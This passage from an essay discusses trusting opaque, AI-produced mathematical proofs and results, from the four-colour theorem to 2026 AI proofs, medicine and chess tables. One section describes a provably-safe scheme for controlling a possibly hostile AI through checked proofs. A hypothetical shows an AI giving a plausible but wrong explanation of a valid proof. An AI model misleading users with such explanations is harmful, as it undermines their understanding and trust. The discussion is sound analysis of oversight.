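The same three mathematicians, with Daniel Sanders, also produced a new proof of the four-colour theorem. They were dissatisfied with the original partly because, as far as they knew, nobody had fully checked even the part meant for human readers. Their proof uses 633 arrangements and still needs a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version that the proof assistant Coq had checked completely. It is about as unclear as before why the theorem is true, but the evidence that it is true is much stronger, and that settled most of the remaining doubts.

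Hadwiger's conjecture may be false for larger numbers of colours. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces a summary that describes one of the results OpenAI released in October 2026 as overturning the conjecture. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a group of manuscripts on the subject and repeats OpenAI's caution that some results without a formal proof could have problems. A correct counterexample would need at least seven colours, so it would not contradict the 1993 theorem.

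### Trusting what has a good record

Most designs, programs and plans have no proof, so their users need another reason to trust them. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek offered one for computer simulations in a 2018 paper, "Grounds for Trust". They accept that some simulations are opaque in the strong sense defined by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, meaning that human limitations prevent anyone from knowing all the steps that matter to the output. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, is that people can still be justified in believing the output if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

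To judge whether a computer simulation is reliable, people can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its outputs match measurements. They can also test whether the results stay much the same when the model changes slightly, look at how well similar simulations did in the past, and ask experts. A weather forecaster, for instance, can learn that next-day forecasts are usually good by comparing decades of them with the weather that followed, without tracing the billions of arithmetical operations behind them.

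Asking experts still relies on some understanding. A meteorologist who rejects a forecast of snow at 25 °C is using what she knows about snow. So computational reliabilism doesn't require an understanding of the computation, but it probably does require an understanding of the subject.

In "Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions" (2019), the philosopher Alex John London responds to people who want doctors to avoid accurate AI systems that nobody can explain. Doctors have never held their other tools to that standard. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium as a mood stabilizer although its mechanism is still uncertain. They relied on evidence that patients did better. London argues that such evidence should take priority over explanation, because medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, and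 a plausible explanation can make a harmful treatment look safe.

People who survive a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if they also have frequent extra heartbeats, so doctors plausibly reasoned that drugs which suppress these beats would save lives. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats very well, but they increased deaths. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a large American study, 1,498 patients received one of these drugs or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

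An ability theorist would reply that these doctors did not understand the condition, since they couldn't predict what would happen if they changed it. That is fair, but the doctors thought they understood it, and only the trial showed otherwise. If people often can't distinguish understanding from a convincing story, they have good reason to rely on a test when it contradicts their explanation. Neither the trial nor the aspirin example shows that a correct explanation would have been worthless, because someone who knows how a drug works may be able to design a better one.

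### Proofs in place of trust

*Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, takes the argument further and proposes that people rely on powerful AI systems only through proofs. People write down what a program must and must not do. An AI system writes the program and a proof that it meets those requirements. A simple checker examines the proof, and the computer runs the program only if the proof passes. The idea extends *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s so that a computer could safely run programs from strangers.

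As with Lean's kernel, it makes no difference who wrote the proof. A system far cleverer than its users, and possibly hostile to them, cannot prove a false statement. The users would have to understand the requirements, but they would not need to understand the program or the proof at all.

Physics already has an example of something close to this division of labour. On October 26th 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the first part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces have a sound mathematical basis. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists checked that the Lean version of the proof, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They accepted the result on November 10th, but wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand"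 the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work. Physicists already trusted the equations because experiments agree with the predictions to extraordinary accuracy.

The committee could check faithfulness because an official statement of the problem existed. Tegmark and Omohundro need such a statement for every property that matters, but there is no agreed mathematical definition of "this program will not hurt anyone". Narrower requirements, such as never writing to another program's memory, are easy to state and well worth proving, so this doesn't refute the proposal.

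### What a bare truth allows

Number theory has the clearest examples of black-box use, because mathematicians have spent decades proving theorems that begin by assuming a conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis is about the *zeta function*, which one can write as the sum

$$1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

for suitable complex numbers s, and extend to almost all others. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every s at which the function equals zero has real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

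The generalized version makes the same claim about a family of related functions, the *Dirichlet L-functions*. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that each function multiplies the terms of the sum by weights that depend on a remainder. For division by 4, for example, the weights for 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 0, −1 and 0, and then repeat. These functions describe how the primes divide into groups by remainder, such as by last digit. Every prime except 2 and 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and up to one million these four groups contain 19,617, 19,665, 19,621 and 19,593 primes. A standard estimate gives about 19,657 for each. If the generalized hypothesis holds, the error in each group never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, which is 1,000 when the limit is one million.

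Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes that large parts of number theory, and some results in computing, are conditional on the generalized version. One of them is a test for whether a number is prime, which Gary Miller published in 1976. To test an odd number n, first write n − 1 as 2ˢ × d, where d is odd. Then choose a smaller number a, the *base*, and find the remainders when

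$$a^d,\ a^{2d},\ a^{4d},\ \ldots,\ a^{2^{s-1}d}$$

are divided by n. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of them is n − 1. If neither happens, n is certainly composite, even though the test gives no factors.

A composite number can pass the test for some bases. For example, 2,047 is 23 × 89, but it passes for base 2. Since n − 1 is 2 × 1,023, the test uses only the remainder when 2¹⁰²³ is divided by 2,047. Dividing 2¹¹, or 2,048, by 2,047 leaves remainder 1, and so does dividing 2¹⁰²³, because 1,023 is a multiple of 11. However, 2,047 fails for base 3. To be sure that a number is prime, we need to know how many bases to try.

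Miller showed that if the generalized hypothesis is true, a composite n must fail for some fairly small base. In 1990 Eric Bach worked out how small, and found that it is enough to try every base up to

$$2(\ln n)^2$$

where ln is the natural logarithm. For n near 10²⁰, ln n is about 46.05 and its square about 2,121, so the limit is about 4,241. Dividing n by every number up to its square root would take about ten billion divisions.

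The reason is roughly that the bases for which a composite n passes belong to a restricted family, and an L-function can detect membership of that family. If every small base belonged to it, the weights of that L-function would agree on too many small primes, which would contradict the hypothesis about its zeros. Bach's argument uses only the location of the zeros, not the reason they are there. A programmer who wants the guarantee can understand even less and just copy the formula.

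In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with the AI model Claude. The next day the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced that several independent checkers had accepted it. But the announcement covers only the ordinary hypothesis, which is about the zeta function. Miller's test needs the version for Dirichlet L-functions, which does not follow from the ordinary one.

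Alpöge's code also contains a theorem for all Dirichlet L-functions, which is the form Bach's limit requires. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that independent checkers accepted this theorem along with the other four main ones. According to Naru News, the Lean communities had not publicly confirmed the generalized part by November 26th, including whether its formal statement means what number theorists intend. Checking this should be a fairly small job, because the formal statements depend only on Mathlib and an expert can read them without opening the 17 million lines. If the statements are faithful, Miller's test with Bach's limit needs no unproved assumption.

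The gain for anyone who tests primes is small. In 2015 Jonathan Sorenson and Jonathan Webster reported an exhaustive computer search showing that twelve bases, the primes from 2 to 37, are enough for every n below about 3 × 10²³. For numbers near 10²⁰, testing these twelve takes far less work than testing 4,241, and the result doesn't depend on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. For a 600-digit number, Bach's limit is almost four million, and programmers normally test a few dozen random bases instead. A composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible bases, so the chance that it passes for 40 random ones is less than one in 10²⁴. Since 2002 there has also been a test, due to Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena, that is always right and reasonably fast in theory, without any unproved hypothesis. The example therefore shows clearly how a bare truth can give people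 a guarantee, but not that they badly needed this one.

### A simplification without a reason

Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, benefited more directly from an opaque proof. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) and Vedomosti's *FT* summarize the Financial Times report of his experience. In October 2026 he found that OpenAI had released a proof, directly relevant to his research, of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. It spared him several technical complications. But the proof gave him no intelligible reason why the result was true, and he said he didn't know whether anybody understood it even now. He thought solving the problem was good for mathematics, but felt that the way it was solved had put everyone in a very strange position.

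Kim's case supports certificates less than it first appears to. According to 72news.ru, nobody had yet verified the proof, so he had an opaque result without a certificate. If somebody finds a mistake in it, he may lose the simplification too. If the proof passes verification, he will be able to skip a difficulty in his research, just as Robertson, Seymour and Thomas did by using the four-colour theorem.

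His adviser, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, told the newspaper that mathematics was never simply about proving results, and that it matters to know why they are true. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy was more cheerful, since AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years. He thought that without it he would probably have died not knowing the answer. Someone who defends certificates can agree with both. Du Sautoy's relief shows that people can value an answer in itself, and Caraiani describes what mathematicians want from their subject, which may be much more than an engineer or a programmer wants from a theorem.

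### Where black-box use ends

People who use a result as a black box get only what follows from its statement and from other things they know. In Business Standard's *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, Datta (2026) writes that the checked proof by itself validates the many results that assume the generalized hypothesis. This is true of results that assume it for Dirichlet L-functions, provided the formal statement is faithful. But mathematicians use the same name for stronger hypotheses about other functions. In 1967, for example, Christopher Hooley gave a conditional proof of a conjecture by Emil Artin, which implies that for infinitely many primes p, such as 7, the decimal expansion of 1/p repeats only after p − 1 digits. Hooley assumed the hypothesis for functions that the new proof does not cover, so his theorem is still conditional. Someone who knew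 only that "the generalized Riemann hypothesis" had been proved could easily think otherwise.

Knowing that a statement is true also does not give anybody the method used to prove it. Nobody can deduce the version of the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions from the ordinary hypothesis alone. According to Naru News, Alpöge wrote that his method extends easily from the ordinary hypothesis to this version. Whatever made that extension easy was in the argument, so someone who knew only that the ordinary hypothesis was true would have had to start again.

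Testing establishes reliability only over the range tested. In the queens problem the misleading record covered only three boards, but a record of more than a billion correct answers can also be misleading. Suppose a programmer uses Miller's test with only the bases 2, 3, 5 and 7, checks it on every odd number above 7 up to three billion, and finds no mistakes. The composite number 3,215,031,751, which is 151 × 751 × 28,351, still passes for all four bases. Bach's limit for a number of that size is about 958, and trying every base up to that limit would have caught the error at base 11.

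London accepts a restriction of this kind and would limit opaque medical systems to tasks on which they have been shown to be accurate. The restriction is easy to follow when the range is as definite as "odd numbers below three billion". It is much harder to follow when a doctor has to decide whether her patient is similar enough to those in the trial. No two patients are alike in every way, so she needs to know which differences matter, and she cannot learn that from the trial's overall success rate.

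## The argument that understanding can come later or be left to machines

A doctor who has to decide which differences between patients matter may eventually learn from researchers how the treatment works, or she may be able to ask an AI system. People who think little is lost when a result is opaque often appeal to both possibilities at once, but the two lead to different conclusions. If understanding merely comes later, people lose something only until somebody finds the explanation. If a machine can extend, adapt and explain the result on request, perhaps no person ever needs to understand it. The second possibility could also make the first less likely, since people who can always ask a machine have less reason to work out the explanation themselves.

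### Intellectual debt

Doctors prescribe modafinil to keep people awake, but nobody knows how it does so, and the manufacturer admits this on the leaflet in the box. In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain compares benefiting from an answer before explaining it to borrowing money. People repay this *intellectual debt* by finding the explanation later, though sometimes they never do.

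His main example is aspirin, which chemists discovered in 1897. He dates the explanation to 1995, but it came in stages. In 1971 John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation, and in 1995 researchers in Chicago showed how the drug attaches to the enzyme that makes them. Before they knew about the enzyme, chemists looking for a better painkiller relied mostly on trial and error. Once they knew about it, and that the body has two versions of it, they could look for drugs that block only one and spare the stomach. They still didn't understand everything, since one of these drugs, rofecoxib, raised the risk of heart attacks, and its maker withdrew it in 2004. The wait for an explanation did little harm to people who took aspirin, but for several decades it held back those who wanted to adapt the drug.

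Like London, Zittrain thinks it is often right to use a drug that nobody can explain. He worries more about what happens when many unexplained results interact. Testing a hundred drugs one at a time takes a hundred trials. Testing every pair would take 4,950, and every group of three 161,700, so doctors discover many bad combinations only after patients have taken them. Someone who knew how each drug worked could guess which pairs to test first.

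He also describes how, in 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen found two sellers on Amazon asking $1.7 million and $2.1 million for an unremarkable used book about flies. The cheaper seller always charged 99.83% of the other's price, presumably to undercut it slightly. The other charged 127.059% of the cheaper price, probably because it had no copy and planned to buy one from its rival if anyone ordered. The two rules raised both prices by about 27% a day, which would take a $50 book past a million dollars in six weeks.

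Each rule was easy to understand, so opacity did not cause the trouble. But the rules were simple enough for Eisen to work out from a few days of prices, which he probably could not have done with two large machine-learning models.

Machine-checked theorems don't interact like this, because no combination of true theorems implies a false one. A mathematician can safely use ten theorems that nobody understands in the same argument, as long as she doesn't misread what any of them states. Zittrain's warning therefore applies much more to drugs, programs and designs, which people have usually tested one at a time.

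### Who repays the debt, and whether anyone can

Somebody has to find an explanation. The mathematician Emily Riehl told Science Friday that if an AI system found a proof people struggled to understand, mathematicians would look for their own. She pointed out that mathematicians celebrate people who find new proofs of old theorems almost as much as people who prove new theorems.

A company that uses an opaque model to set insurance premiums has no such tradition. Zittrain expects industry to be content with answers that work, and fears that funding will draw academics towards producing more of them. Park fears that administrators who see machines generating and verifying proofs will decide they no longer need to pay people to understand them. Zittrain proposes a public balance sheet of intellectual debts, which would record where people rely on answers nobody can explain, and suggests that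 companies deposit widely used data sets and algorithms with universities. Researchers could then try to explain the most dangerous debts first. He accepts leaving an AI system's pizza recipes unexplained, but not its medical predictions.

Some proofs may also be impossible for people to understand, even later. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, compares ordinary trust in other mathematicians' theorems to holding a promissory note. Most people never redeem it, but anyone with the right training could do so by reading the proof. He expects AI systems to produce proofs that nobody could follow in a lifetime, and thinks accepting one would be more like accepting an article of faith.

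The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem may already be an example. It asks whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed by computer that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Their proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Nobody has found a reason the limit falls there, and there may be none beyond the fact that every colouring up to 7,825 fails.

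A survey of opaque results would support the claim that the loss is temporary if it found that people had explained most of them within a few years, and before anybody badly needed the explanation. Mathematicians have begun explaining the proofs of 2026, but the backlog could grow even if they succeed with every proof they attempt. At one a week, they would need almost 14 years to explain the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on a single day.

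### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

The mathematician Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal in 2018, once had an intellectual debt on one of his own theorems. He and Dustin Clausen had developed *condensed mathematics*, which makes it easier to do algebra with objects such as the real numbers, in which points can be close together. The theory's treatment of the real numbers depended on a theorem about what they called liquid vector spaces. Roughly, the theorem is that certain algebraic obstructions vanish. Scholze spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof and still had small doubts about it. He set out the theorem in *Liquid Tensor Experiment* and challenged people to formalize its proof.

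Johan Commelin, who led the work in Lean, had been reluctant to start. He told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he was afraid he would spend two years on the project and then hear people say they already knew the theorem was true because Scholze had proved it. He therefore asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the project's importance, which Scholze did in a blog post in December 2020.

The team worked from Scholze's lecture notes, which Commelin and Patrick Massot had edited and expanded into a blueprint (Scholze, *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment*, 2023). Such a blueprint divides a proof into many small statements, so a volunteer can formalize one of them without knowing what most of the others are for. By June 2021 the team had checked the part that worried Scholze most, and they finished formalizing the main theorem on July 14, 2022 (Lean community, *Completion of the Liquid Tensor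 Experiment*, 2022). The proof needed only minor corrections.

They had also simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze's argument used an abstract construction called a Breen–Deligne resolution, whose existence depends on results from a distant branch of mathematics. The team wrote down only the properties of the construction that the proof needed, and Commelin then noticed that a much more explicit object had the same properties and could be used instead. Lean made this change safer, because it would have rejected the new version if the replacement had broken a later step. However, Commelin must have understood the part he changed very well.

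The formalization helped Scholze understand his proof as well as confirming that his theorem was true. He wrote in 2021 that when he issued the challenge, he had not understood why the argument worked, or why it had to leave the real numbers for a more complicated number system. For one step, the team had to formalize a good deal of geometry about *convex* shapes, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. This made him realize that the proof turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers. He also said he had been unable to keep all the objects in the proof in his head at once, and that Lean had helped people work through it.

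This is good evidence that formalizing a proof can help people understand it later. But Scholze had written the proof himself, and he got the idea by following people who spent months formalizing the proof by hand. If an AI system had formalized it overnight, the convex geometry would still have been in the code, but perhaps nobody would have noticed it. Scholze could, however, have then asked the system what made the proof work.

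### A person and a machine together

In a September 2026 post on *Proofs and Prompts*, Levent Doğan asked why we should expect AI to be able to prove theorems but not to explain them. Gamburd quotes the question and mentions readers who used Claude and ChatGPT to decipher OpenAI's paper. If these systems can explain proofs, someone with an opaque result can work with one, and together they seem to have the four abilities. The person can ask whether the theorem holds without one of its conditions, or ask for a version that suits their problem. They can also ask whether a similar argument contains a mistake, or whether the theorem applies to their situation. Engineers already delegate changes to software in much this way.

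Someone who thinks understanding is an ability can't easily dismiss this. Avigad wants his account to cover algorithms and communities, and mathematicians already share understanding. The classification of the finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite symmetries, originally took about a hundred authors and ten thousand journal pages. As Gamburd notes, no one person has read the whole proof, but someone understands each part. If a hundred people can understand a proof jointly, it would be odd to say that a person and a machine never could.

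*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), by Mario Krenn and colleagues, gave a more detailed account of what machines might contribute. An AI system can act as a microscope, by simulating things that people cannot observe, or as a source of inspiration. Krenn had helped to write Melvin, a program that designed experiments with light, and he and his colleagues could not at first explain why one of its designs worked. When they analyzed it, they found that it merged the paths of photons from different crystals, so that nobody could tell which crystal had produced them. They went on to use the same idea to design many other experiments, but only after they had understood it.

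Krenn and colleagues also considered whether a machine could itself understand something, and in 2022 they thought none yet had. They required it to recognize a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation, apply them in a new context, and pass its understanding on to a human expert. They proposed a test in which a teacher, human or artificial, explains a theory to a student. A referee then questions both, and if the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations, the teacher counts as understanding the theory. A machine that passed could very quickly explain results that people had accepted without understanding. But it would pass by giving a person understanding, so the test doesn't support the idea that people can do without it.

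### What a good explanation has to supply

Don Zagier's 1990 proof about sums of two squares shows how hard explaining can be. It covers primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, such as 13. For such a prime p, list all the positive whole numbers x, y and z with

$$x^2 + 4yz = p$$

For 13, the triples (x, y, z) are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier gave a rule that pairs off the triples and always leaves exactly one without a partner, so the number of triples is odd. Swapping y and z also pairs them off, except for any triple in which y and z are equal. Since the number of triples is odd, at least one must have y equal to z, and for that triple p = x² + (2y)². For 13, the triple (3, 1, 1) gives 9 + 4.

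Anyone with patience can check Zagier's pairing rule, but the rule seems unmotivated. *Beyond World Models* (2025) reports that many mathematicians find the proof easy to verify and hard to understand. It argues that a machine which only represents each state of the proof, and how one leads to the next, could confirm that the rule leaves one triple over. From that alone, the machine could not identify this as the crucial step or explain why anyone would have chosen those triples. The argument concerns what such a representation contains and doesn't test what any particular AI system can explain.

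In 2007 Alexander Spivak found a picture that removes most of the mystery. He drew each triple as a windmill, with an x-by-x square in the middle and four y-by-z rectangles around it, so that the total area is p. There are usually two ways to divide the same outline into a square and four rectangles, and Zagier's rule swaps them. An AI system can now explain the proof by repeating what people have written about windmills, but to explain a new proof, it would have to find such a picture itself.

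Gamburd gives a reason to doubt that systems will explain proofs as well as they prove theorems. Developers reward them mainly when a proof passes the checker, and a proof gets no extra reward if people can follow it. This training could change, but a checker costs almost nothing to run, while developers would have to pay people to judge explanations, and those people might prefer a satisfying explanation to a correct one.

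### Explanations without certificates

When an AI system produces a proof and then explains it, the checker confirms only the proof. Suppose someone asks why dominoes can't cover a chessboard without two opposite corners, and the system replies that the top and bottom rows now have seven squares each, so neither can be filled exactly. The conclusion is true and the proof is valid, but the explanation is wrong, though it sounds plausible. Removing two corners on the same side, a1 and a8, also leaves seven squares in the top and bottom rows, yet dominoes can cover that board by Gomory's theorem, because the missing corners have different colours.

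The user could have discovered this by asking what else the explanation implied and running a solver on the other board. He may not need to understand much to do this, but he does need to suspect that the explanation might be wrong. He could also ask for a short Lean proof that uses the explanation. A system would fail to turn the remark about rows into a proof but would succeed with the colouring argument. This is a strong check when the explanation is precise enough to formalize, which a remark such as "the real difficulty is in the third step" is not.

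The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warned in a 2024 paper, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, that scientists who rely on AI may believe they understand more than they do. They called one form of this an *illusion of explanatory depth*. Scientists may also think they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit their tools, or treat a tool as objective although it reflects its makers' choices and data. Messeri and Crockett feared that AI would lead scientists to produce more while understanding less.

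Part of their case comes from psychology experiments that did not involve AI. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented natural phenomena, such as a glowing rock. People who read that scientists had fully explained the phenomenon rated their own understanding higher than people who read that scientists had not, though nobody received an explanation. The effect disappeared when people were told that the scientists' explanation was secret. Someone with an AI system always has an explanation within reach, so he may be especially likely to overestimate his own understanding. He would then have little reason to ask the questions that would give him the four abilities.

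*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) raises a different objection. It imagines an AI system that develops a body of new theorems, then writes textbooks, records lectures and answers questions about them. The paper accepts that this would be useful, as a good teacher is, but argues that something would still be missing, because new ideas in mathematics come from people's ever-deeper understanding of the old ones. This seems right if people have to decide where mathematics goes next. The objection has less force for an engineer who learns the material well from the textbook, because she would understand it whoever wrote it.

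### Somebody has to ask

A person and a machine together have the four abilities only if the person asks the machine the right questions. According to Park, deciding what to prove and recognizing whether a formal statement means what people intended are matters of human judgment. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao warns that people now have 100,000-line proofs that nobody understands, perhaps not even the people who wrote the prompts.

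*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports Tao's observation that the people who prompt AI for these results often cannot answer questions about them or give talks, and that fewer seminars, collaborations and newcomers tend to follow. Tao thinks that responsible use of AI could support all of these. His observation is an impression rather than a count, but it suggests that a machine's ability to explain a result doesn't ensure that anybody learns enough to discuss it.

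Kirgis and colleagues tested a more ambitious division of labour in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar. Two papers are far too few to give a failure rate, and later systems may do better. Still, the original authors knew the subject well enough to judge the results. A user who had relied on the agents to understand the work would have had working code and no obvious reason to reject it.

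People may also lose that judgment if they stop using it. Chuma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and others of experienced doctors in Poland who used AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. A few months after they began using it routinely, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so other changes may explain some of the drop, and it concerns recognizing growths rather than understanding a theory. But if the same thing happens to engineers, a person and a machine that work well together at first could do worse as the person contributes less.

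An experiment could test the joint-ability claim fairly directly. Researchers could give two groups the same verified result and the same AI system, but teach only one group why the result holds. Both groups would then extend the result, adapt it, look for errors in similar results and use it in new situations, including some where it fails and nobody warns them. If the groups did equally well, that would support the claim, at least for results of that kind. If the untaught group did well when somebody pointed out a problem but badly when they had to notice it themselves, the AI system would be making up for most of what they lacked, but they would still need to know when to ask it.

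## Can people extend a result they do not understand?

The psychologist Charles Judd ran a simple version of that experiment in 1908. Two groups of boys practised throwing darts at a target under twelve inches of water. Light bends as it leaves water, so the target is not quite where it appears, and Judd explained this to only one group. Both groups learned to hit the target about equally well. Then Judd changed the depth to four inches. The boys who knew about refraction adjusted quickly, while the others kept making the correction that had worked at twelve inches. Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder repeated the experiment with air guns in 1941 and also found an advantage for the boys they had taught, though a smaller one.

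The untaught boys had a reliable method but didn't know why it worked, which didn't matter until the depth changed. With more practice they would presumably have mastered the new depth too, but then had to start again at the next one. Only the taught boys could generalize, in roughly the sense of Hills's list. Throwing darts is very different from proving theorems, however, and the evidence about harder subjects is less clear.

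### Working out the reasons

Students can read a whole proof without asking why each line is there. In 2014 Mark Hodds, Lara Alcock and Matthew Inglis gave undergraduates a short booklet that taught *self-explanation*, the practice of stopping after each line to explain to yourself how it follows from earlier lines and what you already know. Students who used the booklet did better than a control group on a test about a proof. Eye-tracking showed that they looked back and forth between lines more often, and in a lecture course the benefit remained weeks later. In 2018 Kiran Bisra and colleagues combined 69 such comparisons across many subjects, with almost 6,000 participants, and found an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations. That puts the average student who self-explained ahead of about 71% of those who did not.

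In such experiments both groups usually have the same text, so the results show what people gain by working out reasons they can find in it, but not how much they lose when a proof offers no reason a reader could find. Answering questions about a proof is also easier than extending it.

People learn much more from studying some proofs than others. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld proposed in 2014 that an explanation is whatever produces understanding in people who take it in properly. If he is right, whether a proof explains anything depends partly on human memory. People can keep only a few items in mind at once, so they learn most from a proof that focuses on one property and treats every case the same way.

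An example that the philosopher Marc Lange uses shows the difference. On a calculator keypad, choose a row, a column or a main diagonal, type its three digits, and then type them backwards, as in 123321 or 951159. There are sixteen such numbers, and all of them are multiples of 37. Sixteen divisions prove this without giving any hint of the reason. But the digits along each line go up or down in equal steps, so they are a, a + d and a + 2d, and the number they make is

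$$111{,}111a + 12{,}210d = 1{,}221\,(91a + 10d)$$

where 1,221 is 33 × 37. Anyone who has seen this can add 135531 to the list, although 1, 3 and 5 are not in a line on the keypad, and knows that all these numbers are multiples of 33 as well. The person who did the sixteen divisions knows neither fact, though a few minutes of experimenting with the calculator might turn up both.

### A perfect table of chess moves

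Since the 1980s, chess players have had *endgame tables*, which give perfect answers without reasons. Each table covers every position with a given set of pieces and records who wins, how quickly, and with which move. A computer builds the table by working backwards from the final positions. The answers are certain if the program is correct, but the table contains no plans or principles.

In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built such a table for king and two bishops against king and knight. Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had published a defensive position for the knight in 1851, and experts had believed ever since that it was good enough for a draw. Thompson's table showed that the bishops nearly always win, though they can need up to 66 moves. Nobody had an explanation for the win to replace the old reasons for expecting a draw.

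The British endgame scholar John Roycroft then tried to learn the ending from the table. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988), a Turing Institute research report, describes him as the world's foremost in his field. When researchers tested him, he had achieved "at least partial mastery" of the ending but had not mastered all of it. The same ending led Michie and Bratko (1987), in *Ideas on Knowledge Synthesis Stemming from the KBBKN Endgame*, to consider how people might get usable knowledge out of such a table.

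Roycroft was one person, and he could not be compared with an expert who had been taught an explanation, because no one had an explanation to teach. A good explanation might have taken him much further, or the ending might be too irregular for any short explanation to cover. His partial success supports both sides, since he gained some general skill from bare answers, but he was an exceptional student of endgames and had to find the patterns himself.

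Michie and Hayes-Michie moved on to a harder ending, two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines from the table and asked them to divide it into phases of play. Only three replied, and all three asked for their comments to stay private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the problem had awed the grandmasters, although some may have had other reasons for not answering, such as lack of time. In the 1990s, however, the grandmaster John Nunn turned several of Thompson's tables into practical advice, in books such as *Secrets of Pawnless Endings*. Ordinary players can now learn things from his explanations that very few of them could have worked out from the tables.

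### Learning from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its moves are extremely strong, but unlike the entries in an endgame table, they come with no proof. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the internal activity of its neural network for patterns that might correspond to chess concepts people did not yet have. They kept a pattern only if examples of it could improve another network's play and if it was unusual by the standards of human games. They then chose positions that illustrated each concept well.

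Four top grandmasters took part in the study, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better at the end than at the start. The study had no control group of equally strong players who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to an odd kind of puzzle. With only four players, chance could also play a part.

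The grandmasters received no explanation in words. They saw moves, as Roycroft had, but somebody had already sorted the examples into groups that each shared one idea. If the improvement is real, a well-chosen set of answers can teach some of what an explanation would. But choosing the set took a lot of research, and the learners were among the best in the world at seeing the point of a chess move.

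### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid does well if one chooses the unit cleverly. Suppose the unit is √65 grid steps. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², every point far from the edge has 16 others at exactly that distance. Multiplying 65 by 17 gives 1,105, and with √1,105 as the unit every such point has 32. Each further prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 doubles the number again, but it also lengthens the unit, so the grid has to be larger. The number of pairs therefore grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, or more exactly that the maximum is

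$$n^{1+o(1)}$$

where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. On the same day Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, published a shorter proof that they had checked themselves, with comments on it. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, attribute this version to five mathematicians, but those are only the first five, alphabetically, of the paper's nine authors. The nine had access to OpenAI's proof before the public did. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI had asked to check it, recalls spending the following weekend on possible variants, so the work must have taken at least several days.

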